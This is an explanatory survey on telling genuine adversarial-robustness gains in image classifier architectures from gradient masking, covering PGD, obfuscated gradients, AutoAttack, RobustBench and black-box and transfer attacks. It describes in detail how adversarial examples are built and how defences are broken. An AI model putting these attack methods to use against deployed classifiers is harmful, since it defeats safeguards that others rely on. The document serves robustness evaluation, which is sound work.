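# Telling Real Robustness Gains from Gradient Masking in Image Classifier Architectures

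## What robust accuracy measures and how masked gradients inflate it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Since about 2013, researchers have tried to build classifiers that resist such inputs. Some change the network's architecture by using a new activation function (the simple nonlinear function between layers), a different input stem (the first few layers) or a different way of pooling features. They then attack the old and new networks and report that the new one keeps more of its accuracy. Sometimes the new network is harder to fool, but in other cases the change only weakens the attack, and a better attack later brings the accuracy back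 down.

### Attacks and adversarial training

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that no change within a set limit can make it misclassify. In the usual definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of the original x and the model misclassifies it. The distance is most often the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value on the 0–255 scale may change by at most 8. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it is usually 4/255.

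Most evaluations in this field are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and weights. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands white-box attack also withstands an attacker who knows less, but a model that withstands the less informed attacker may still fail against a white-box attack.

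Knowing the weights lets the attacker use gradients. Training computes how the loss (a number that is large when the model is wrong) changes with each weight, and moves the weights downhill. An attack holds the weights still, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves the image uphill. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the ℓ∞ norm as

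$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ is the weights, y the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of permitted changes, and Π is the projection, which for ℓ∞ clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step. The attack starts at a random point within the limit and can restart from others. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step.

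Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a nested problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change δ to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss small on those changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it, and this approximation matters a good deal for claims about architectures.

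### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly after an attack. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it can depend on the attack. With the same weights and ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

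Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the missing amount a formal definition. They call it the model's "obscurity" to an attack: the true adversarial risk (the average loss at the worst permitted inputs) minus the risk that the attack measures. Written for accuracy, and calling the difference the attack's shortfall,

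measured accuracy = true accuracy + shortfall,

where the shortfall is never negative. Comparing two models means subtracting one such line from the other:

measured gain = change in true accuracy + change in shortfall.

Suppose that an ordinary network and a copy with a new activation function are both truly 50% robust. The attack fails to find existing adversarial examples for 1 image in 100 on the first network and 4 in 100 on the second. The measured accuracies are then 51% and 54%, and a paper can report a gain of 3 points when there is none. The measurements would be the same if the new network were truly 53% robust and the attack missed 1 image in 100 on both networks. An equal shortfall doesn't affect the measured difference between the networks, but an unequal one does, and here a difference of three images in a hundred is enough to produce the false gain.

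For small networks the shortfall is measurable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded a whole network as a set of linear and integer constraints and had a solver either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. They ran this on networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and set the result beside PGD's. Two of their networks differ in size, with about 4,800 and 48,000 units, and both went through the same kind of robust training. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results are these:

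| Limit ε | Network | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Small | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | Large | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 0.11–0.12 |
| 0.3 | Small | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.3 | Large | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 4.42–4.49 |

The ranges come from a few images on which the solver ran out of time. At ε = 0.3 the larger network looks 3.0 points better under PGD but is actually about 1.6 points better, so nearly half of the measured gain arises because PGD overstates the larger network's accuracy by more. At ε = 0.1 PGD slightly understates the larger network's advantage. None of these networks had an obvious gradient-masking component. Even without one, a single PGD attack can misstate the difference between architectures by one or two points, at least at large perturbation limits on small networks like these.

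The error can reverse the ranking of networks. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compared networks with two-valued weights and activations, trained against weaker or stronger perturbations and tested at the same perturbation limit. The networks trained against stronger perturbations had higher verified accuracy but lower PGD accuracy.

Exact verification cannot handle networks as large as those in most architecture papers. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues handled had about 107,000 units, and it was trained with a robust training method that makes verification easier. For larger networks, the true robust accuracy remains unknown, and researchers can only lower the upper bound with stronger attacks until it stops falling.

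### Where the shortfall comes from

Gradient-based search sometimes misses an adversarial example that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows an MNIST image of an eight on which PGD with ε = 0.1 could not change the network's answer, although a complete solver found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. The adversarial region occupied only a corner of the permitted set, and the gradients around the original image did not lead there.

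An attack can also fail because it maximizes the wrong objective. PGD raises the loss, usually cross-entropy, as a proxy for causing an error, but a higher loss does not always bring the input closer to being misclassified. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a small three-class network in which the permitted input with the highest loss is still correctly classified, so running PGD for more steps would not help.

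Some evaluations never attack the whole model. One defense placed a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier and scored 75% at ε = 2/255 against adversarial examples built for the classifier alone. The denoiser was differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues could run PGD through both networks together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial examples, so the attack fails to find them. A masked gain is a rise in measured robust accuracy that comes from gradient masking, or from anything else that weakens the attack, with no matching rise in true robust accuracy.

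### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the standard account of how model design produces masking. It examined nine defences that were accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. The paper reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, though many writers now use it for masking in general. It distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

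**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. The cause is usually a step that rounds or quantises. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. The output is constant between thresholds, where the derivative is zero, and jumps at each threshold. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels cause the same problem, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it in networks whose internal values have been heavily quantised. The ReLU activation, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, causes much less trouble. It has no derivative at exactly zero, but its slope is correct on either side, and PGD copes with it. Athalye and colleagues got around quantising layers with BPDA, which runs the real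 layer forwards and substitutes a smooth one when computing gradients. This reduced the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training from 50% to 0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

**Stochastic gradients** come from layers that draw random numbers at test time, so a gradient that is correct for one draw may mislead for the next. One such defence dropped neurons at random, with those that had large activations more likely to be kept. Another resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and padded it randomly with zeros. Its designers attacked a fixed handful of resizing patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy, but considered an attack over all patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

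**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a model repeats a computation many times before it gives an answer. Differentiating through such a loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Purification steps are the usual cause. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to adjust each image pixel by pixel towards something more probable before classification. Its claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 dropped to 9%. Uesato and colleagues reduced it to about 10% with an attack that uses only the model's outputs and so doesn't need to differentiate the loop.

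A component can mask gradients in more than one way. The neuron-dropping defence was random, and it also divided by numbers close to zero, which made its gradients explode.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without any unusual layer. Training against a one-step attack may make the network robust, or it may curve the loss surface so sharply around each image that a single gradient step no longer gives an effective attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the second outcome in ImageNet networks. In a standard Inception v3 network, the directions of one-step and multi-step attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, which fell to 0.02 after one-step adversarial training. The average gradient size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the masking came from the gradients' direction rather than their size. The trained network's error rate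 was 26.6% on one-step perturbations computed on the network itself and 36.3% on those computed on an undefended Inception v4.

### Why architecture claims are especially exposed

Changing a network's architecture changes the function that an attack has to differentiate. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks and their settings suit standard networks, and that any architectural change is likely to affect how well they work. The baseline in an architecture paper is usually a standard network, often a ReLU network after ordinary adversarial training, which is the type of model on which researchers developed PGD. PGD seems to overstate the robustness of such networks only modestly. Uesato and colleagues tried a gradient-free attack on one for CIFAR-10, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, though they call this result far from conclusive. How well PGD works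 on the new architecture is unknown, so any error in the comparison is likely to overstate the new network's robustness relative to the baseline's.

Adversarial training makes this worse, because the attack used in training also has to pass through the new component. If the component weakens that attack, the network trains on easier examples, and its true robust accuracy can fall while its measured robust accuracy rises.

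Thermometer encoding, trained adversarially with a version of PGD adapted to its discrete inputs, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. A stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for plain adversarial training on an ordinary network. The apparent gain of 33 points was therefore a loss of 17, though the exact size of the loss is unknown because 30% and 47% are both upper bounds. Athalye and colleagues attributed the loss to the weak attack used in training, which never exposed the model to strong adversarial examples it could adapt to.

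The pattern recurred in 2020, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although nearly all of the original papers had included an attack designed for the defence. One common fault they list is the claim that a defence combined with adversarial training is more robust than either alone. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself.

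Papers now commonly report checks for gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds an activation-rescaling module to a ResNet-18 and compares the network with and without it under the same adversarial training. It varies PGD from 1 to 200 steps and ε from 2/255 to 64/255, and also tests with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, as expected. Curves like these would reveal an attack that had failed completely. They are weaker evidence for a gain of a few points, because accuracy can fall just as smoothly when the attack overestimates robust accuracy by 4 points as when it overestimates it by 1. The AutoAttack comparison is therefore stronger evidence for such a gain.

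### Masked and misattributed gains

A gain can also be real but misattributed. In that case, the new network is more robust because of a longer or better training recipe, extra training images or more parameters, rather than the architectural feature that gets the credit.

Network size also affects robust accuracy and is easy to overlook. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the width of a small MNIST network and widened a CIFAR-10 residual network tenfold, and found that larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss against the same attack. The smallest networks, when trained against PGD, always predicted the same class. A new block that adds channels or layers can therefore raise true robust accuracy whatever its design.

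A stronger attack will shrink a masked gain but not a misattributed one. Finding a misattributed gain requires retraining the old architecture with the same recipe, data and number of parameters as the new one, then checking whether the difference remains. One result can have both faults. In Tjeng and colleagues' pair of MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, about 1.4 points of the measured 3.0-point gain came from PGD doing worse on the larger network. The other 1.6 points were real, but the larger network had ten times as many units and four convolutional layers instead of two, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra depth itself contributed anything.

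## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

For a network too large to verify exactly, the best estimate of its robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. Until 2020, the designers of a new defence usually chose the attack and its settings themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, so nobody has to tune it. Croce and Hein built it because PGD, which most papers relied on, can fail without any outward sign, since it returns an accuracy figure whether or not its search worked.

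### How PGD fails silently

Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value differs between models. Croce and Hein ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, on 43 models defended against ℓ∞ perturbations. Momentum with a step size of ε/4 did best on average, but not on every model. More iterations do not make up for a poor step size, because the loss usually stops rising after a few. A 1,000-step PGD attack may therefore be little stronger than a short one.

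The cross-entropy loss causes a different failure. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p that sum to one. For an image x with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

If a three-class network gives logits of (5, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the network's output by 40 changes the logits to (200, 80, 40). Their order stays the same for every image, so the new network makes the same classifications as the old one and has the same true robust accuracy. But the second class now has a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which is far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic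 can hold, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores zero for both wrong classes and exactly one for the correct class. Every term in the gradient is then zero, so PGD changes no pixels and returns its starting point.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced the network's accuracy to 40.22%.

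### The four attacks

**APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces the fixed step size with a rule. Its update also adds momentum, so that each move is three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the previous move:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^k))\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

Here z is an intermediate image (not a logit) and η is the step size. It starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel in one step. At set checkpoints APGD decides whether to halve it. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search has a long time to explore at first and narrows faster later. APGD halves the step in two situations:

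- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. With cross-entropy, it reached a lower accuracy than the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. The exceptions were mostly models on which PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these models mask gradients, because a search with steps that large is closer to a guided random search.

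**Targeted APGD with the DLR loss.** To remove the dependence on scale, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The subscripts (1) and (3) mark the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the largest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive only when another class has the largest logit. It equals (2 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.75 for the logits (5, 2, 1) and −120/160 = −0.75 for (200, 80, 40), so multiplying the logits by 40 does not change the loss or its gradient.

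AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to push the image into a chosen class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because, when t is the third-ranked class, the numerator and the old denominator would differ only in sign, leaving the loss stuck at −1 with zero gradient. The formula needs at least four classes. The attack runs once for each of the nine classes with the highest logits after the correct one, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack found more adversarial examples than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.5 points.

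**Targeted FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction, instead of maximizing the loss within ε. At each iteration, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat and moves towards it while staying near the original image. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is no larger than ε. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes too much memory with a thousand classes, so AutoAttack again uses nine target classes.

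**Square Attack** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients cannot mislead it. It is a random search that changes the image in square patches at random positions and keeps the total change close to the edge of the permitted set. The search keeps a new patch only if it improves the attack's objective. In AutoAttack, the patches start at 80% of the image's area and shrink as the search goes on. The search may need many queries to find a rare adversarial example.

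| Attack | What it seeks | Uses gradients | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | High loss within ε | Yes | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | A chosen wrong class within ε | Yes | 9 targets × 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest change that reaches a chosen class | Yes | 9 targets × 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | A wrong answer within ε | No | 5,000 queries |

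An image counts as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail. This worst-case rule matters because different attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the four attacks, in the order of the table, left accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77%. Together they left 26.93%, more than two points below the strongest attack alone.

### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

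Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, including 8 that lost more than 30, and between 1 and 7 points for most of the others. One MNIST model's accuracy fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

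The drops changed the order of the models as well as their scores. Four CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 illustrate this:

| Training method | Reported accuracy | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |

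All four networks are wide residual networks (a common design with many channels per layer), and the last three differ from the first mainly in their training. Bilateral training reportedly beat standard adversarial training by almost 20 points, but under AutoAttack it is 17 points worse. APGD with cross-entropy gave even higher accuracies than the papers had reported, so replacing PGD with APGD would not have shown that any of the three was less robust than reported, but the DLR loss and FAB did.

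No single attack in AutoAttack was the strongest on every model. Croce and Hein compared each model's accuracy under each attack with its accuracy under the best attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but under 12 for targeted APGD with DLR. Square Attack was usually the weakest on colour images and the strongest on MNIST. For networks with random layers, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step, as in EOT, and drops FAB. It gave lower accuracy than all nine published figures they checked, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

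Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the last word. They recommended it as the minimal test for any new defence.

### RobustBench's entry rules

AutoAttack became the standard test of a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, created to separate real progress from overestimated robustness. The leaderboard accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

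- Its gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero.
- Its forward pass is fully deterministic.
- Its forward pass contains no optimisation loop.

These conditions roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. The organisers set these rules because models that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They acknowledge an exception for defences with provable robustness, such as those that classify many noisy copies of an image and certify the majority answer. A model can follow all three rules and still appear more robust under AutoAttack than it is, since its gradients may be non-zero and deterministic but point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

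For this reason, RobustBench also accepts adaptive evaluations by outsiders, which use attacks designed for a particular model. Croce and colleagues want to show the best known robust accuracy of each model, and they treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. They particularly invite adaptive evaluations of models for which AutoAttack has raised a warning, partly to stop designers from tuning new defences to AutoAttack.

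RobustBench ranks whole models, so a model's rank doesn't show which part of the model is responsible for its score. In a version of the CIFAR-10 list that runs to 2024, entries with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, have accuracies from 54.92% to 67.73%. This 12.8-point range comes entirely from differences in training methods and data.

### What the warnings detect

The code that accompanies the attack, *auto-attack*, has included automatic checks since September 2021 for cases in which the standard version may be unsuitable. According to its documentation there are five:

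- **Randomness.** AutoAttack runs the classifier several times on the same images and warns if the accuracy or the logits vary. The remedy is the version for randomised models.
- **Probabilities instead of logits.** It warns if the model's output is already a probability distribution, as it is after a softmax layer. The predicted class is the same, but the arithmetic can become unstable and weaken the gradient-based attacks.
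- **Zero gradient.** It warns if the gradient of the DLR loss is zero at APGD's starting point for any image. A quantising layer typically causes this, and the documentation suggests BPDA or a black-box attack.
- **Square Attack improves the result.** It warns if Square Attack lowers the accuracy that remained after the gradient-based attacks. An attack with less information should not do better, so this suggests that something in the model hampers gradient-based search.
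- **Optimisation at inference.** It warns if the classifier calls the software library's gradient functions while it is classifying an image. Such a model usually changes its input before classification and needs an adaptive attack.

These checks can miss gradient masking. The zero-gradient check runs only at the start of the search, so it misses gradients that vanish later and gradients that are never zero but point the wrong way. Square Attack can reveal such a fault only if its 5,000 random queries find adversarial examples that the other attacks missed. If all four attacks fail for different reasons, AutoAttack reports high accuracy without a warning.

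### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that none of the five checks tests for, in which gradients mislead an attack. Many attacks raise the margin loss, z_max − z_y, where z_y is the correct class's logit and z_max is the largest logit among the wrong classes. The gradient of this loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises z_max and one that lowers z_y. If the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger part even where that fails to produce an adversarial example.

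Their illustration has a single input value, x = 0, which the attacker may change by up to 2 in either direction. Near zero, the correct class's logit falls quickly as x increases, and the rival's logit rises more slowly as x decreases. The combined gradient therefore leads the attack to x = +2, where the classification is still correct. Following the rival's logit alone would have led it to an adversarial example at x = −2.

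Ma and colleagues built the margin decomposition attack for this. It spends its first 20 steps on only one of the two parts of the margin loss and the remaining 80 on the full loss, switching parts at each restart. On 6 of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, it lowered accuracy by more than 2 points beyond the best of four existing untargeted attacks. Those six included feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, which had each lost more than 20 points in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation.

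Those three methods all use label smoothing, which moves some of the training target from the correct class evenly to the other classes. This trains the network to give all wrong classes similar scores, so the gradient that would raise any one of them becomes small. Ma and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same architecture with and without label smoothing. With standard adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%. The apparent gain of 5.8 points came entirely from gradient masking. An architecture paper would report the same false gain if it used PGD to compare a new network trained with label smoothing to an old one trained without it.

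Targeted attacks avoid most of the problem because they try each rival class in turn. Ma and colleagues combined their attacks into an ensemble, which lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on 13 of the 17 models, but never by more than 0.40 points. On the models without strongly imbalanced gradients, the two ensembles differed by at most 0.05 points.

### How large the remaining error is

Other attempts to beat AutoAttack have found similarly small differences on ordinary models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, an algorithm that chooses the attacks in an ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that fool the most additional images per iteration. The ensemble is limited to 1,000 iterations in total, while AutoAttack uses 1,900 on its gradient-based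 parts alone. Liu and colleagues built the ensembles on two older CIFAR-10 networks and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench models. For 29 of these models, the ensembles gave a new lowest robust accuracy. Yet on the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the improvement over AutoAttack was between 0.01 and 0.09 percentage points.

Recent work on APGD supports this and also measures how much weaker the evaluation becomes when only part of AutoAttack is run. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared versions of APGD on twelve adversarially trained networks in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. On the six ℓ∞ models where they ran both attacks, APGD with cross-entropy gave accuracies 2.8 to 6.2 points higher than targeted APGD. The targeted attack took about seven times as long on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 (1,938 seconds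 against 272). Their faster alternative starts from a cross-entropy gradient, spends a few steps moving away from the class ranked tenth, and then continues with the untargeted DLR loss. On the same six models, it came within 0.7 points of targeted APGD, and within 0.2 on five.

The best combination of untargeted and targeted attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.20 points more than the targeted attack alone on any of the twelve models. The largest difference was on a network that uses MeanSparse, an operator that blocks some gradients.

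Agreement between ensembles is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the ensembles share attacks. AutoAE's candidates include APGD with both of AutoAttack's losses, and the ensemble of Ma and colleagues keeps two of AutoAttack's four parts. If all gradient-based searches of this type fail on a model, these ensembles will agree on a figure that is too high. One model in Croce and Hein's evaluation can be checked without relying on any attack. Its designers trained an MNIST network so that they could prove at least 93.32% of test images robust at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack found 93.96% robust accuracy, which is at most 0.64 points too high. The published attack figure, 96.38%, was at least 2.42 points too high.

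### Can AutoAttack judge a gain of one or two points?

When two related networks are compared, the attack's errors on each partly cancel. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results include two pairs of WideResNets that differ in depth and width but come from the same adversarial training study. On CIFAR-10, the larger network's robust accuracy is 3.20 points higher when APGD uses cross-entropy and 3.44 points higher when it uses targeted DLR. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 4.06 and 3.89 points. Cross-entropy overstates all four accuracies by about 3 to 5 points, but it misstates the gains by only about 0.2 points. This error should be even smaller with the full AutoAttack, so if two conventional networks share a training recipe, a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack is unlikely to come from the attack.

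The number of test images may matter more in such a comparison. A robust accuracy near 60% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.5 points. For the 27.6% that Croce and Hein measured on 1,000 ImageNet images, it is about 1.4 points. Testing both networks on the same images usually reduces the error of the difference, but a one-point gain on 1,000 images means the new network withstood the attack on a net ten more images. Differences between training runs add uncertainty that testing more images does not remove.

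AutoAttack's shortfalls on two models can't be assumed to cancel when one model has a new component that changes how gradients behave. AutoAttack has overstated robust accuracy by tens of points on some deterministic, differentiable networks, including one with a denoising front end and one that combines an image at several resolutions. An unfamiliar component could produce a false gain of two points as easily as one of forty, and the smaller gain would be harder to notice.

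The separate results of the four attacks provide some evidence in these cases. In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was less than one point higher than under targeted DLR for standard adversarial training, but more than 25 points higher for the three methods in the table that lost their advantage. If this gap is much wider on the new network than on the baseline, the attacks do not work equally well on the two, and researchers need to test the new network with an attack designed for its new component before crediting the gain to the architecture.

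## Black-box attacks, transfer attacks and tests of the attack itself

When a new layer makes a network's gradient misleading or uninformative, all the attacks that follow that gradient can fail. An attacker can instead use the network's outputs, as Square Attack does, use the gradient of a similar model, or replace the suspect layer with a substitute when computing the gradient. Researchers can also test the attack itself, for example by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

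### Attacks that use only the outputs

The most direct substitute for a gradient is a finite difference. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is one at pixel value i and zero elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so one full gradient takes 6,144 runs of the network, two per value. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image needs 301,056. The ZOO attack estimates gradients numerically and then descends along them.

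The size of h matters when a layer has flat stretches. Suppose a layer rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one decimal place, and one pixel is 0.62. A tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the true derivative is zero, and so is a finite difference with h = 0.001. With h = 8/255, about 0.031, the raised pixel is 0.651 and rounds to 0.7, while the lowered one still rounds to 0.6. The losses now differ, and the attacker learns which way to move the pixel.

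Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) saves queries by changing all pixels at once. It draws n random directions v, each a list of +1s and −1s as long as the image, and averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + h v_j) - L(x - h v_j)}{2h}\, v_j$$

For one pixel, each term in the average contains that pixel's own slope plus contributions from all the other pixels, which have random signs and so tend to cancel. Using a hundred directions takes 200 runs of the network for an image of any size, but the estimate is noisy. Uesato and colleagues proposed SPSA for testing defences and used it to break PixelDefend. Carlini and colleagues note that it can work on loss surfaces that are hard to optimise over, though its many settings are difficult to tune. A related method, NES, needs fewer queries but finds adversarial examples that are further from the original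 image.

All these methods use the model's scores, so a model that rounds or thresholds its scores can block them. Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class. The best known, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image the model gets wrong and moves towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers. It tries random steps and rejects those that make the prediction correct again. The smallest changes it finds are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, according to Carlini and colleagues, but it needs many more queries.

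Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-free and gradient-based attacks image by image, since averages over the test set can hide differences. If the gradient-free attack succeeds on more than a very few images where the gradient-based attack fails, that is strong evidence of masking. Finding no such images is much weaker evidence that the gradients are sound, because the search may have run out of queries, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomised models commonly defeated the gradient-free attacks of the time.

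### Transfer from a surrogate

A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and tries them on another, the target. These examples often fool the target even when the two models differ in architecture or training data. Because the attack never uses the target's gradient, it can succeed where masking has stopped PGD. Tramèr and colleagues used a transfer attack to expose the masking in their Inception v3.

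An image that fools the target is a real adversarial example, however the attacker obtained it, but a low transfer rate from an independently trained copy is only weak evidence that the target is robust. Let m be the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so that m is positive when a model is wrong. If the surrogate's m and the target's m differ by at most η anywhere in the permitted set, every image for which the surrogate's m exceeds η also fools the target. Nothing keeps η small when the surrogate is a copy of the target trained separately from different random starting weights, so few of the copy's adversarial examples may transfer even if the target has plenty of its own.

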